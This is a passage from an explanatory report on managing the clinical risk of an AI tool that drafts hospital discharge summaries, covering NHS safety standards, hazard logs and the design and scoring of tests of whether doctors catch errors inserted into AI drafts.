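The standards also entitle the hospital to see more than ISO 14971 does. A device manufacturer may keep its ISO 14971 file private, apart from the residual risks disclosed in the instructions or labelling. Under DCB0129, it must give the hospital its Clinical Safety Case Report, including any controls that it transfers to the hospital. The doctor's review is an obvious control to transfer, because the manufacturer has no authority over the hospital's doctors. The manufacturer may lower its risk score on the assumption that doctors will review the drafts, and the hospital may copy that assumption into its own log, so both could rely on the review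 without either having tested it.

NHS teams score risks on a five-by-five matrix. This version comes from the safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

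A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable. A score of 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A score of 2 is tolerable where further reduction would not be worthwhile, and a score of 1 needs no action. One death counts as major and several deaths as catastrophic. The likelihood categories are defined in words rather than frequencies, so two careful teams could easily put the same hazard in different categories. For example, "low" means that the harm could occur but on the great majority of occasions will not, and "very low" means a negligible or nearly negligible possibility.

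### Legal force and the current review

The legal duty to comply with the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 is weaker than NHS England suggests when it calls compliance "legally required" in *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that the standards rest on section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally obliged health and care bodies to "have regard to" them. Under that duty, a body must take a standard into account and should have a good reason for departing from it.

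Parliament has since strengthened section 250. An amendment in force since 7 July 2025 changed the duty to "must comply", and another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows it to cover IT suppliers. The duty for the present versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 is still to have regard to them, but NHS England says future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers.

Contracts can require more than the law does. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026) makes DCB0129 compulsory for suppliers under several NHS contracts, including those for general practice and community pharmacy software. Where necessary, NHS England may add "clinical witnessing sessions" to examine how the product and its controls work in real use. Such a session could show whether users check a draft properly, but only if the draft contains errors.

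The standards are under review. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, Clinical Safety Officers and other experts. Every group wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and all identified gaps, including in the governance of AI. Participants also thought the current arrangements for ensuring compliance were insufficient.

A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England asked 41 questions, and only one, on whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology, dealt specifically with AI. That question was in an optional part of the questionnaire. NHS England expects to base any changes to the standards' requirements on a different part. Respondents could still propose new requirements in that part, but this design makes it more likely that AI will be covered in the guidance than in the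 requirements. NHS England has promised a report on the responses but does not appear to have published it yet.

Official guidance on AI scribes already counts clinician review as a control. In version 2 of its scribing guidance, under the heading "Ensure appropriate controls", NHS England told hospitals to "ensure users review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". It also listed overreliance and automation bias among the risks that hospitals would need to mitigate, and overreliance would undermine that review. NHS England recommended training, audits of documentation and simple ways to correct errors. These might help, but a hospital could follow that advice without learning how many errors its clinicians miss. NHS England published version 3 on 29 July 2026.

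ISO 14971 is also a national standard in the United States, where AAMI (2019), a medical technology association, adopted it. The main difference from England is who has to do the work. The FDA regulates device manufacturers, so it does not require hospitals to keep a hazard log, though an American hospital with the same discharge-summary tool could still write the entry described below.

### Two ways of finding hazards

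Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, works from the bottom up. The team divides a process into steps and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect. For the discharge-summary tool, the steps might be to retrieve the chart, pick out the medicines to continue, write the list, show it to the doctor, check it, sign it and send it. The writing step could fail, for example, by leaving out a current medicine.

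In a common form of FMEA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. Suppose the missing anticoagulant scores 9 for severity and 3 for occurrence. If the team believes doctors will nearly always notice the gap, it might score detection at 2, for a total of 54. If it believes they will usually miss it, it might score detection at 8, for a total of 216. An untested guess about doctors could therefore move the hazard from the middle of the list to the top.

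The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, starts from the whole system. The UK Ministry of Defence describes it in MOD's *SWIFT* as a combination of checklists and team brainstorming, first developed for the chemical industry. A team for the discharge-summary tool, with a doctor, a ward pharmacist, a GP and someone from the supplier, might ask:

- What if the ward pauses a drug in the morning and restarts it after the tool has written the draft?
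- What if the doctor who signs the summary has never met the patient?
- What if the hospital records some anticoagulants on a separate chart?
- What if the supplier updates the model and its typical mistakes change?

The question about a paused drug involves a hazard that a step-by-step analysis could easily overlook, because no single step fails. The tool reads the chart correctly and the ward restarts the drug correctly, but the summary is still wrong because nobody refreshed the draft.

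Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012), in *Beyond FMEA*, suggest that teams can use SWIFT alone or as a first stage that makes more efficient use of bottom-up methods. They found only limited evidence on how well it works in healthcare. Still, a staged approach makes sense for the hospital: a what-if session to find the situations that matter, then FMEA for the medicines list, where details count. The DCB standards describe several methods, including SWIFT, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*

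### A hazard log entry for a missing anticoagulant

The hazard log lists each hazard, its causes, its controls and the risk that remains. A tester could not design a test from an entry as vague as "summary may be inaccurate". Hazards are hard to describe well, and White devoted a thesis to a framework for writing meaningful hazard descriptions in health IT. The entry below mostly follows the fields in the NHS hazard log for its Core Information Standard, with an added row for evidence.

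| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft discharge summary omits an anticoagulant that the patient should continue |
| Description | The doctor signs the draft without restoring the drug. The GP practice treats the omission as a decision to stop it, and the patient goes without |
| Potential clinical impact | Stroke or another serious clot, causing death or permanent disability |
| Possible causes | The ward had paused the drug when the tool wrote the draft; the tool dropped a line from a long list |
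| Existing controls | GPs, pharmacists and patients query some omissions |
| Initial risk | Major consequence, low likelihood: 3 |
| Proposed control | The doctor compares the draft with the medication chart and restores any missing drug before signing |
| Evidence that the control works | None yet |
| Residual risk | 3 until a test supports a lower score |
| Owner | Clinical Safety Officer |

With the invented figures from earlier, the hospital would expect one stroke in 13 years if doctors made no check, which a team might reasonably call a low likelihood. If doctors missed two thirds of the omissions, the figure would be one in 19 years, and the likelihood would still be low. If they missed only 5%, it would be one in about 250 years, which is perhaps near enough to negligible for "very low". On the matrix, a major consequence scores 3 at low likelihood and 2 at very low, so a careless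 review would leave the score unchanged and a thorough one would bring the risk into the tolerable range.

It also matters whether a team lists a control as existing or proposed. NHS England's log template has columns for initial risk and existing controls, and people interpret them very differently, according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*. Safehand, a training firm, runs more than 25 courses a year, and the question of how to fill in these columns always comes up. If the hospital listed the doctor's review as an existing control, it might score the initial risk at 2 and decide that nothing more was needed. If it listed the review as a proposed control, it would be crediting the review with lowering the risk from 3 to 2, and someone would be more likely to ask for the evidence.

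The separate anticoagulant chart from the what-if session needs its own entry. If the tool never reads that chart, it will omit the anticoagulant for every patient who takes one, and several patients could die from the same fault. The consequence is therefore catastrophic, so the risk scores 3 even at very low likelihood and 4, which is unacceptable, at low likelihood. The hospital should insist that the supplier fix the retrieval before the hospital considers what doctors might notice.

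### From "the clinician reviews the draft" to a testable statement

The control "The clinician reviews the draft" could be carried out every time and summaries could still leave the hospital with the anticoagulant missing. The lower risk score is justified only if doctors who review drafts usually notice the omission and restore the drug correctly.

Doctors' professional duty to check what they sign establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but not how often mistakes will happen. A supplier might argue that a hospital is entitled to rely on this duty, but accountability made no significant difference in the experiment with pilots.

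To make the claim testable, the team must first decide how many failures it can accept. Suppose it wants no more than one summary a year to leave the hospital without a needed anticoagulant. The tool produces about 15.6 drafts a year with this omission, so doctors may miss at most 1/15.6 of them, or 6.4%. The team rounds this down to 5%. A hospital can't set a sensible target for its doctors without knowing how often the tool errs. If the supplier's accuracy data showed that the tool omits the drug from one draft in 50 instead of one in 100, the number of faulty drafts would double and the acceptable miss rate would fall to 3.2%.

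The team also has to specify who does the checking and in what conditions. A consultant pharmacist with one draft and a quiet room would probably find more omissions than a junior doctor at the end of a shift, and it is the junior doctor who will sign the summaries. The hospital could rewrite the control like this:

> When a draft summary omits an anticoagulant the patient should still take, the junior doctor reviewing it will restore the drug at the correct dose, or hold the summary back and query it, in at least 95% of cases. This applies to doctors from the hospital's wards who have the full record available and four more summaries waiting.

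This statement can turn out to be false. A doctor fails by its standard if they only write "continue usual medicines" or add apixaban at the wrong dose.

The hospital can't test every entry in the log this way and doesn't need to. It can start with the entries where the consequence is major or worse and the residual score depends on someone noticing an error. It should not assume that a good result for one kind of error applies to another, because doctors who catch a 25 mg dose of bisoprolol may still overlook that apixaban is missing.

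## Building and running a test of error detection

The hospital's hazard log lists errors that could hurt a patient, such as a tenfold dose or a missing anticoagulant. To build a test from these entries, the hospital has to find out which errors the tool actually makes, put some of them into drafts, and watch doctors review those drafts in conditions similar to those on the ward. Most mistakes in building or running the test make doctors seem better at catching errors than they are.

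### Finding out what the tool gets wrong

The most careful method is to compare outputs with their sources sentence by sentence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues did this in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) with 450 GPT-4 notes, most of them written from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of a note and whether the note omitted anything clinically relevant. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

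Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a fabrication, and 44% of these were major. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 17% of these omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. But omissions were so much more common that the average note had 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major fabrications, so a test with only fabrications would leave out the more frequent type of major error.

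The team also sorted the fabrications by type. In 43% the model invented something, in 30% it reversed a clinically relevant fact, in 17% it mixed up unrelated topics, and in 10% it gave a speculative cause. The reversals worried the team most, because a reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true.

A hospital should use this method but not rely on the rates. The 450 notes came from 18 experiments, most with different prompts and workflows, and the results varied widely. One prompt produced 4 major fabrications in 25 notes, while a workflow that first extracted a list of facts produced 25 major fabrications. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI and were improving its product. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

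It takes less work to ask users what errors they find. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. On a form that took a median of 38 seconds to complete, they recorded whether the draft had misattributed, omitted or invented anything, or showed bias, and rated each error's severity from 0 to 5. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes and fabrications in 11.5%. In 19 notes (5.3%), they found an error they rated 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose in the plan or a CT scan missing from the draft.

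Errors like these are good candidates for a test because they came from a real clinic. The 5.3% figure is less useful because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. If they missed two thirds of the serious ones, as physicians did in the Biro simulation, the true figure would be about 16%.

Voluntary feedback is an even weaker measure of how often errors occur. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments from a large American hospital system, where 470 physicians had used a scribe in 50,123 encounters. Only 55 of them left comments, and one physician wrote 151 of the 467. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. The comments can still suggest what to test. The largest group of safety comments, 18.5%, concerned medication, including misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions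 for tapering a drug.

Error rates also depend on how strictly errors are defined. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used AI models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors and then to try to refute each one. After this check, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. They then had a sample of the candidate errors reviewed again under a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, and the share that the reviewing model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital that receives an error rate from a supplier should therefore ask what counted as an error, who looked for it and what they compared the note with.

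Recent models may fabricate less but still leave things out. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 2 of 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained fabrications and 25 had omissions. This is another reason for the hospital to include omissions in its test.

### What a doctor has to do to notice an error

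Once the hospital has a list of likely errors, it can sort them by what a doctor would need in order to notice each one. Some are visible in the draft. A doctor who knows bisoprolol can catch the 25 mg dose without opening the medication chart. Contradictions within the draft also belong in this group.

Other errors can be found only by checking the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary of a simulated primary care record attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. A clinician who read the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. Doctors routinely increase diabetes medication for worsening control, so nothing in the summary's explanation would arouse suspicion.

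Omissions are a third group of errors. To notice that apixaban is missing from the draft, the doctor has to remember that the patient takes it or compare the draft with the chart.

An advice tool's output can be consistent with the patient's record and still be wrong. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, asked an AI model to complete the plans in 20 eye-clinic notes and compared them with the doctors' own plans. They warn about errors that could look correct at first. For example, a six-month review seems reasonable for glaucoma but is too long for a patient who may not be using the drops reliably. Other advice may be out of date or correct only in another country. Testers will probably need a specialist to write errors like these.

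Sometimes the source itself is wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes five simulated consultations scripted with 20 interpreter mistakes to see whether AI scribes would copy them into the notes. The hospital has the same problem if a ward charts a drug at the wrong dose and the tool copies the error. Such errors belong in the hazard log but not in the test, because a doctor could compare the draft with the chart perfectly and still send out the wrong dose.

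### Inserting errors that matter

Testers can use the tool's own errors or insert errors into its drafts. The tool's own errors are realistic, but testers can't work out what share the doctors missed unless they know where all the errors are, and if one draft in 20 has a serious error, they would need hundreds of drafts. Inserting errors solves both problems, but inserted errors may be easier to spot or odder than real ones. A sensible compromise is to collect errors that the tool made in a trial and copy them into other patients' drafts.

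Each inserted error has to be worth correcting. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, developed a procedure for this. They wanted to test automated scoring systems rather than clinicians, but the steps carry over:

1. They drew up a list of 13 error types from the medical literature and revised it with a panel of clinicians.
2. Two AI models had to agree that a type suited a particular answer. An answer that mentions no drug can't contain a dose error.
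3. Another model inserted a single error and otherwise left the answer as it was.
4. Software checked the edit against set limits, and a further model checked that the error was present, could affect care and didn't disturb the flow of the text.
5. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs, each consisting of an original answer and its altered version, with two reviewers for each pair.

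Even after the automatic checks, reviewers concluded in about one review in five that the error would not change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements concerned invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and needlessly urgent advice. Agreement rose to 84% when these four types were excluded. Reviewers agreed strongly about wrong doses.

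A hospital could include an error in the test only if two clinicians, working separately, say that it would change care and agree on the right correction. Without this review, the hospital might mark doctors down for ignoring something trivial. In a similar review for Lyell and colleagues' prescribing study, a pharmacist independently graded the nine errors and judged one potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

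The size of an error affects how often people catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study outside medicine, experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If the same is true of dosing errors, a tester could raise the detection rate by choosing bigger errors, so the test report should state how big they were.

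Omissions are hard to create. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. They failed in 44% of attempts, mostly because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. If the hospital's testers delete apixaban from the medicines list but overlook "apixaban restarted on day 4" in the narrative, the draft contradicts itself. A doctor who spots that contradiction might still have missed a true omission.

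Testers also need to check the drafts they treat as correct. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians and found that every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. If a draft contains an error the testers missed, they will count a doctor who fixes it as having rejected a correct output.

### How many drafts should be wrong

Testers want to include many errors, because each one gives them a result. But serious errors may be rare on the ward, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

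The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a breast screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to be in a study, but none reported recognising an added case. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers.

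The two conditions differed in setting as well as in the frequency of cancer, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. This hardly matters for a hospital planning a test, because its own test will differ from the ward in both respects. The radiologists did better in the laboratory, and doctors may likewise do better in the hospital's test than on the ward.

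Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things does not reliably change. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and the analysis found no evidence that professionals were immune. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people.

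These studies mostly involve people searching images, whereas a doctor with a draft can also skip the search altogether by not opening the chart. Their findings are consistent with research on automation complacency, though. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable. On the other hand, *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises evidence that people rely more on a better system, but by less than the improvement would justify.

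A more accurate tool can therefore still be safer overall, but by less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose an update cuts serious errors from 100 to 10 in every 1,000 drafts, but the share that doctors miss rises from 12% to 30%. The number of missed errors that could affect patients then falls from 12 to 3, a fourfold reduction, although the tool's serious errors fell tenfold.

The hospital can't realistically test at the true error rate. If one draft in 100 is wrong, a doctor would have to review 400 drafts to see four errors, which at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours. With four errors in 20 drafts, the same doctor needs an hour and 40 minutes. But errors are then 20 times as common as in real work, so doctors will probably catch a larger share of them in the test than they would on the ward. If a third of doctors don't notice in the test that apixaban is missing,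 the hospital has no reason to expect better on the ward, but a good result is weaker evidence of how doctors will perform there.

### Written cases, working copies and physical simulation

Written cases are the cheapest setting for a test. Doctors read a patient's details and an AI output, on paper or in an online form, and say what they would do. Many doctors can take part, and they all see the same material. Written cases can show whether doctors recognise an error when the evidence is in front of them, but not whether they would have looked for that evidence themselves, because it is already on the form, for example as a medication chart next to the AI's draft.

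A working copy of the software comes closer to real use. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for messages that patients send through online portals. The copy holds 6,941 real messages from 497 patients and runs separately from the live record. Users can compare the same conversation with and without the AI's suggestions. The team demonstrated it to physicians, a nurse and others in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. They didn't measure the AI's accuracy or run a usability trial, and a system cut off from live care can't show effects on response times and similar outcomes.

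Two of the team's difficulties would invalidate a test of error detection. Users asked for more information about the patients so that they could assess the outputs, and doctors can't check a draft without the patient's record. The software that removed patients' names also masked some names of medicines. The hospital can avoid both problems by writing a complete record for each of a set of invented patients.

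A working copy can log which pages doctors open, how long they spend and what they change, but it cannot reproduce a doctor's memory of the patient. On the ward, some doctors sign summaries for patients they have looked after all week, and others for patients they have never met. A test with invented patients resembles signing for a patient the doctor has never met.

Physical simulation adds a manikin, a team and an emergency. Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, asked 12 expert paediatric diabetologists each to lead a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, with help from a GPT-4 chatbot that had the current guidelines. The researchers observed the teams, gave the experts a questionnaire and interviewed them afterwards. On a scale from −3 to +3, the experts rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability.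 They said they had to filter long-winded suggestions when they had the least attention to spare.

Written cases would probably not have revealed that problem. But Monzani and colleagues do not report how many of the chatbot's errors the experts caught. They conclude that the chatbot increased mental workload, though they had no team without it for comparison. Each expert also managed only one case, which is typical of a method that needs so many people and so much equipment.

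Testers of a drafting tool can borrow the useful parts of a physical simulation. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* describes a simulated ward round for junior doctors, with bleeps going off and loud background noise. The hospital could add the bleeps to a working copy of its own software.

### Participants, instructions and working conditions

The test should use the clinicians who will sign the summaries. Lyell and colleagues used medical students in their final two years, only 6% of whom reported any training in electronic prescribing. The physicians in the California pilot had volunteered as early adopters. Picking names from the rota will give a hospital a more representative sample than asking who is interested in AI.

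Doctors new to the tool haven't had time to get used to it being right, so they may check its drafts more closely than a colleague who has signed 500 good ones. Testing only new users may therefore overestimate how well doctors will catch errors later. Before deployment the hospital has no experienced users of its own, but it could recruit some from another hospital that has the tool, or at least begin the test with several correct drafts.

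What participants are told affects what the test measures. If testers ask doctors to find the errors, they learn how well doctors search when they know errors are present. To learn what doctors do from habit, testers have to be less specific. Lyell and colleagues presented their study as an evaluation of new software and told participants that its alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", so they should always double-check. This wording is honest and doesn't reveal the number of errors, but it clearly reminds participants to check. Clinicians may catch fewer errors on a ward where nobody repeats that reminder.

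Because participants don't know the full purpose, the hospital should ask an ethics committee to review the plan. Doctors should agree in advance that the testers will withhold some details until the end, and that managers won't see individual results.

Testers should measure how long doctors spend on real discharge summaries before they set the pace of the test. If the ward normally allows five minutes for each draft, doctors given 15 minutes may check everything and those given 30 seconds can check almost nothing, so neither result shows how well they would catch errors at work. Testers can add time pressure without a stopwatch by showing doctors a queue of unfinished summaries.

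An interruption will reach every doctor in the test if it comes as soon as they open a draft. Lyell and colleagues found that interruptions made no difference to how many errors participants missed, but the interruptions came only while participants were looking at drug information. In 62 scenarios the interruption never happened, presumably because the participant didn't open that information, and the researchers left those scenarios out of the analysis. But people who don't check are the ones a tester most wants to keep in the analysis.

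Participants should hear nothing about their results until the whole test is over, since feedback would reveal how often errors occur.

### Comparison arms

Lyell and colleagues gave every participant some scenarios with no software support, some with correct alerts and some with faulty alerts. In the faulty scenarios, the software failed to warn about a real error and warned about a safe drug. Participants missed 49% of the prescribing errors without support, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with faulty ones. If the study had included only the faulty alerts, the researchers could have blamed the software for all the misses, even though participants missed nearly half of the errors without it.

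A test of a drafting tool needs the same three conditions. In the arm without AI, doctors write the summary from the record, and some of them will forget the apixaban too. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, notes that clinicians wrote from transcripts contained slightly more fabrications but fewer omissions than the AI's notes. Testers include correct drafts to measure how often doctors make a good draft worse or waste time rewriting it. No doctor should see the same patient twice, so testers give different versions of a case to different doctors.

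For an advice tool, testers can ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. If a doctor then changes a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, the advice has clearly misled them. A doctor who was wrong from the start may just have found the case hard. Lyell and colleagues describe a study in which Goddard and colleagues made this comparison with general practitioners and found that wrong advice led them to change correct prescribing decisions to incorrect ones.

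Doctors who write down their own answer before seeing the tool's advice may stick to that answer. If the real software shows its suggestion immediately, the test could underestimate how many doctors will follow it. Testers can address this by showing a second group the advice straight away. The technique suits drafts less well, because a doctor who has just listed the patient's medicines from the chart has already done most of the checking.

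### A protocol for the discharge-summary tool

The hospital decides to test ten junior doctors on 20 drafts each, four of them with inserted errors. That makes 200 reviews, 40 of which involve a wrong draft. The testers choose four kinds of error from the hazard log and the tool's own past mistakes:

| Inserted error | Where the doctor could notice it | Proper correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bisoprolol 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg | In the draft, from knowledge of normal doses | 2.5 mg, as on the medication chart |
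| "No further imaging needed", although the radiologist asked for a repeat chest X-ray in six weeks | In the radiology report | Restore the request and its date |
| Type 2 diabetes in the history of a patient who doesn't have it | In the record of past diagnoses | Delete the diagnosis |
| Apixaban missing from the medicines | On the medication chart | Restore the drug at the charted dose |

They then proceed as follows:

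1. The testers create 20 invented patients in a training copy of the electronic record and run the tool on them.
2. A ward pharmacist and a GP separately compare every draft with the record, and the testers correct any mistakes they find.
3. The testers make a second, wrong version of eight drafts, using each kind of error for two patients. Two other clinicians confirm that each error would change care and write down the proper correction.
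4. A pharmacist who knows that there are errors, but not where, looks for them without a time limit. The testers replace any that the pharmacist can't find.
5. Each doctor reviews the drafts in two sessions of ten, with two wrong drafts in each. Five doctors see the wrong versions for the first four patients and the correct versions for the other four. The remaining five doctors see the reverse. The order is random, except that every doctor starts with three correct drafts.
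6. In each session a telephone call interrupts one wrong draft and one correct draft just after the doctor opens it. The caller asks for a simple dose calculation.
7. The doctor signs each summary when it is ready to go to the GP. The software saves the original draft, the signed version, the pages the doctor opened and the times.
8. A tester interviews each doctor after the second session.

Before they start, the doctors hear that they are helping to evaluate a new tool, that it is usually accurate but can make mistakes, and that they should treat every patient as real. If the hospital can spare ten more doctors, those doctors write summaries for some of the same patients without a draft.

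The tester begins the interview by asking what the doctor thought the study was about and whether anything in the drafts looked odd. After the doctor answers, the tester reveals the inserted errors and asks about each one the doctor missed. If the doctor claims to have checked the chart, the tester compares this with the log, because doctors may misremember, as the pilots did. Finally, the tester asks the doctor not to discuss the errors with colleagues until everyone has finished.

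Each kind of error occurs in only ten reviews, too few to establish that doctors restore a missing anticoagulant 95% of the time.

### Faults that spoil a test

Some faults become apparent only in the results, so the testers should know what to look for:

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| An inserted error is too obvious | Every doctor fixes it within seconds without opening the record |
| An error is trivial or open to argument | Doctors say in the interview that they saw it and chose to leave it |
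| An omitted fact survives elsewhere in the draft | Doctors who restore it mention the other passage |
| A "correct" draft contains a real error | Several doctors make the same change to it |
| Doctors guess the purpose | They check much more after finding the first error, or ask how many are left |
| News of the errors spreads | Doctors tested in the second week do much better than those in the first |
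| The test allows too much time | Reviews take far longer than on the ward |
| The record is easier to reach than in real life | Doctors open the chart for nearly every draft, although ward logs show that they seldom do |
| A tester gives hints | Results differ according to which tester was in the room |

As with the acceptance criteria, the testers should decide before the first session which of these signs would lead them to discard a draft or repeat a session.

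## Measuring what users notice, correct and miss

Suppose the ten junior doctors have now signed their 200 summaries. The 40 drafts with an inserted error produced these results, all invented:

| Inserted error | Reviews | Noticed | Properly corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisoprolol 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| "No further imaging needed" | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| False diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
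| Apixaban missing | 10 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 40 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

### Detection, correction and missed errors

The first three measures all have the number of inserted errors underneath:

- detection rate = errors noticed ÷ errors inserted = 28/40 = 70%
- correction rate = errors properly corrected ÷ errors inserted = 24/40 = 60%
- missed-error rate = errors still present after the check ÷ errors inserted = 16/40 = 40%

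The correction rate is easier to measure than the noticing rate, because testers only have to compare the signed summary with the correction that two clinicians wrote down beforehand. There is less evidence of whether a doctor noticed an error, but a change to the line containing the error is good evidence, and so is a remark about it in the interview before the tester reveals the errors. A doctor's claim to have noticed an error should not count if it is made only after the tester has revealed them.

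Doctors noticed four errors but did not correct them. Two doctors typed 10 mg of bisoprolol from memory, one deleted "no further imaging needed" without adding the repeat X-ray, and one wrote "continue usual medicines" instead of listing apixaban. These doctors needed easier access to the record. The 12 errors that nobody noticed are a different problem, because the doctors who missed them had no reason to check the record.

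Requests for a second opinion make it harder to count how many errors clinicians catch. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 physicians to choose drug doses for simulated patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The abstract reports 92%, which also includes requests for a senior opinion. Asking a senior colleague is often the right thing to do, but the physicians also wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice, and in 36% after seeing safe advice, so a request doesn't show that they had spotted an error. Testers who count these requests as catches when the output is wrong should also count them as rejections when it is right.

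Some missed errors matter more than others, so testers can weight them by severity:

weighted missed-error rate = sum of (severity × errors missed) ÷ sum of (severity × errors inserted).

Suppose the hospital's clinicians use the 0 to 5 severity scale from the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, and give a 5 to both the wrong dose and the missing apixaban, a 4 to the X-ray and a 2 to the false diabetes. The weighted rate is then 68/160, or 42.5%. The weights are a matter of judgement. In the Californian pilot, a false statement that a patient had diabetes was rated 4, and using 4 here would lower the rate to 41%.

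Neither figure shows that doctors missed the omitted anticoagulant in eight of ten reviews, so the hospital should also report each serious error separately. Ten reviews is a small sample, but restoring the drug in only two of them would be practically impossible if doctors did so 95% of the time, the rate required in the hazard log.

### False rejections and signal detection

A doctor who refused to sign any draft would let no errors through, and would be no use to the hospital. Every correction rate therefore needs a second figure beside it:

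false rejection rate = correct outputs rejected or changed for the worse ÷ correct outputs reviewed.

In the invented test, doctors spoiled 8 of the 160 correct drafts, or 5%. Suppose doctors at a second hospital take the same test and also correct 24 of the 40 errors, but spoil 64 correct drafts, or 40%. They delete correct diagnoses and change correct doses. Although both groups correct the same number of errors, the second is much worse at telling wrong drafts from correct ones.

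Signal detection theory quantifies this difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for people who oversee AI. It separates sensitivity, how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. One can picture each draft arousing some suspicion in the reader. Wrong drafts arouse more on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position measured from the midpoint between the averages. It is positive for a reader who is reluctant to object and negative for one who objects readily.

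Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to workplace tests in which people check AI-assisted work. If *H* is the share of errors corrected and *F* the share of correct material changed,

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25, 40% into −0.25 and 5% into −1.64.

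| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected (*H*) | 60% | 60% |
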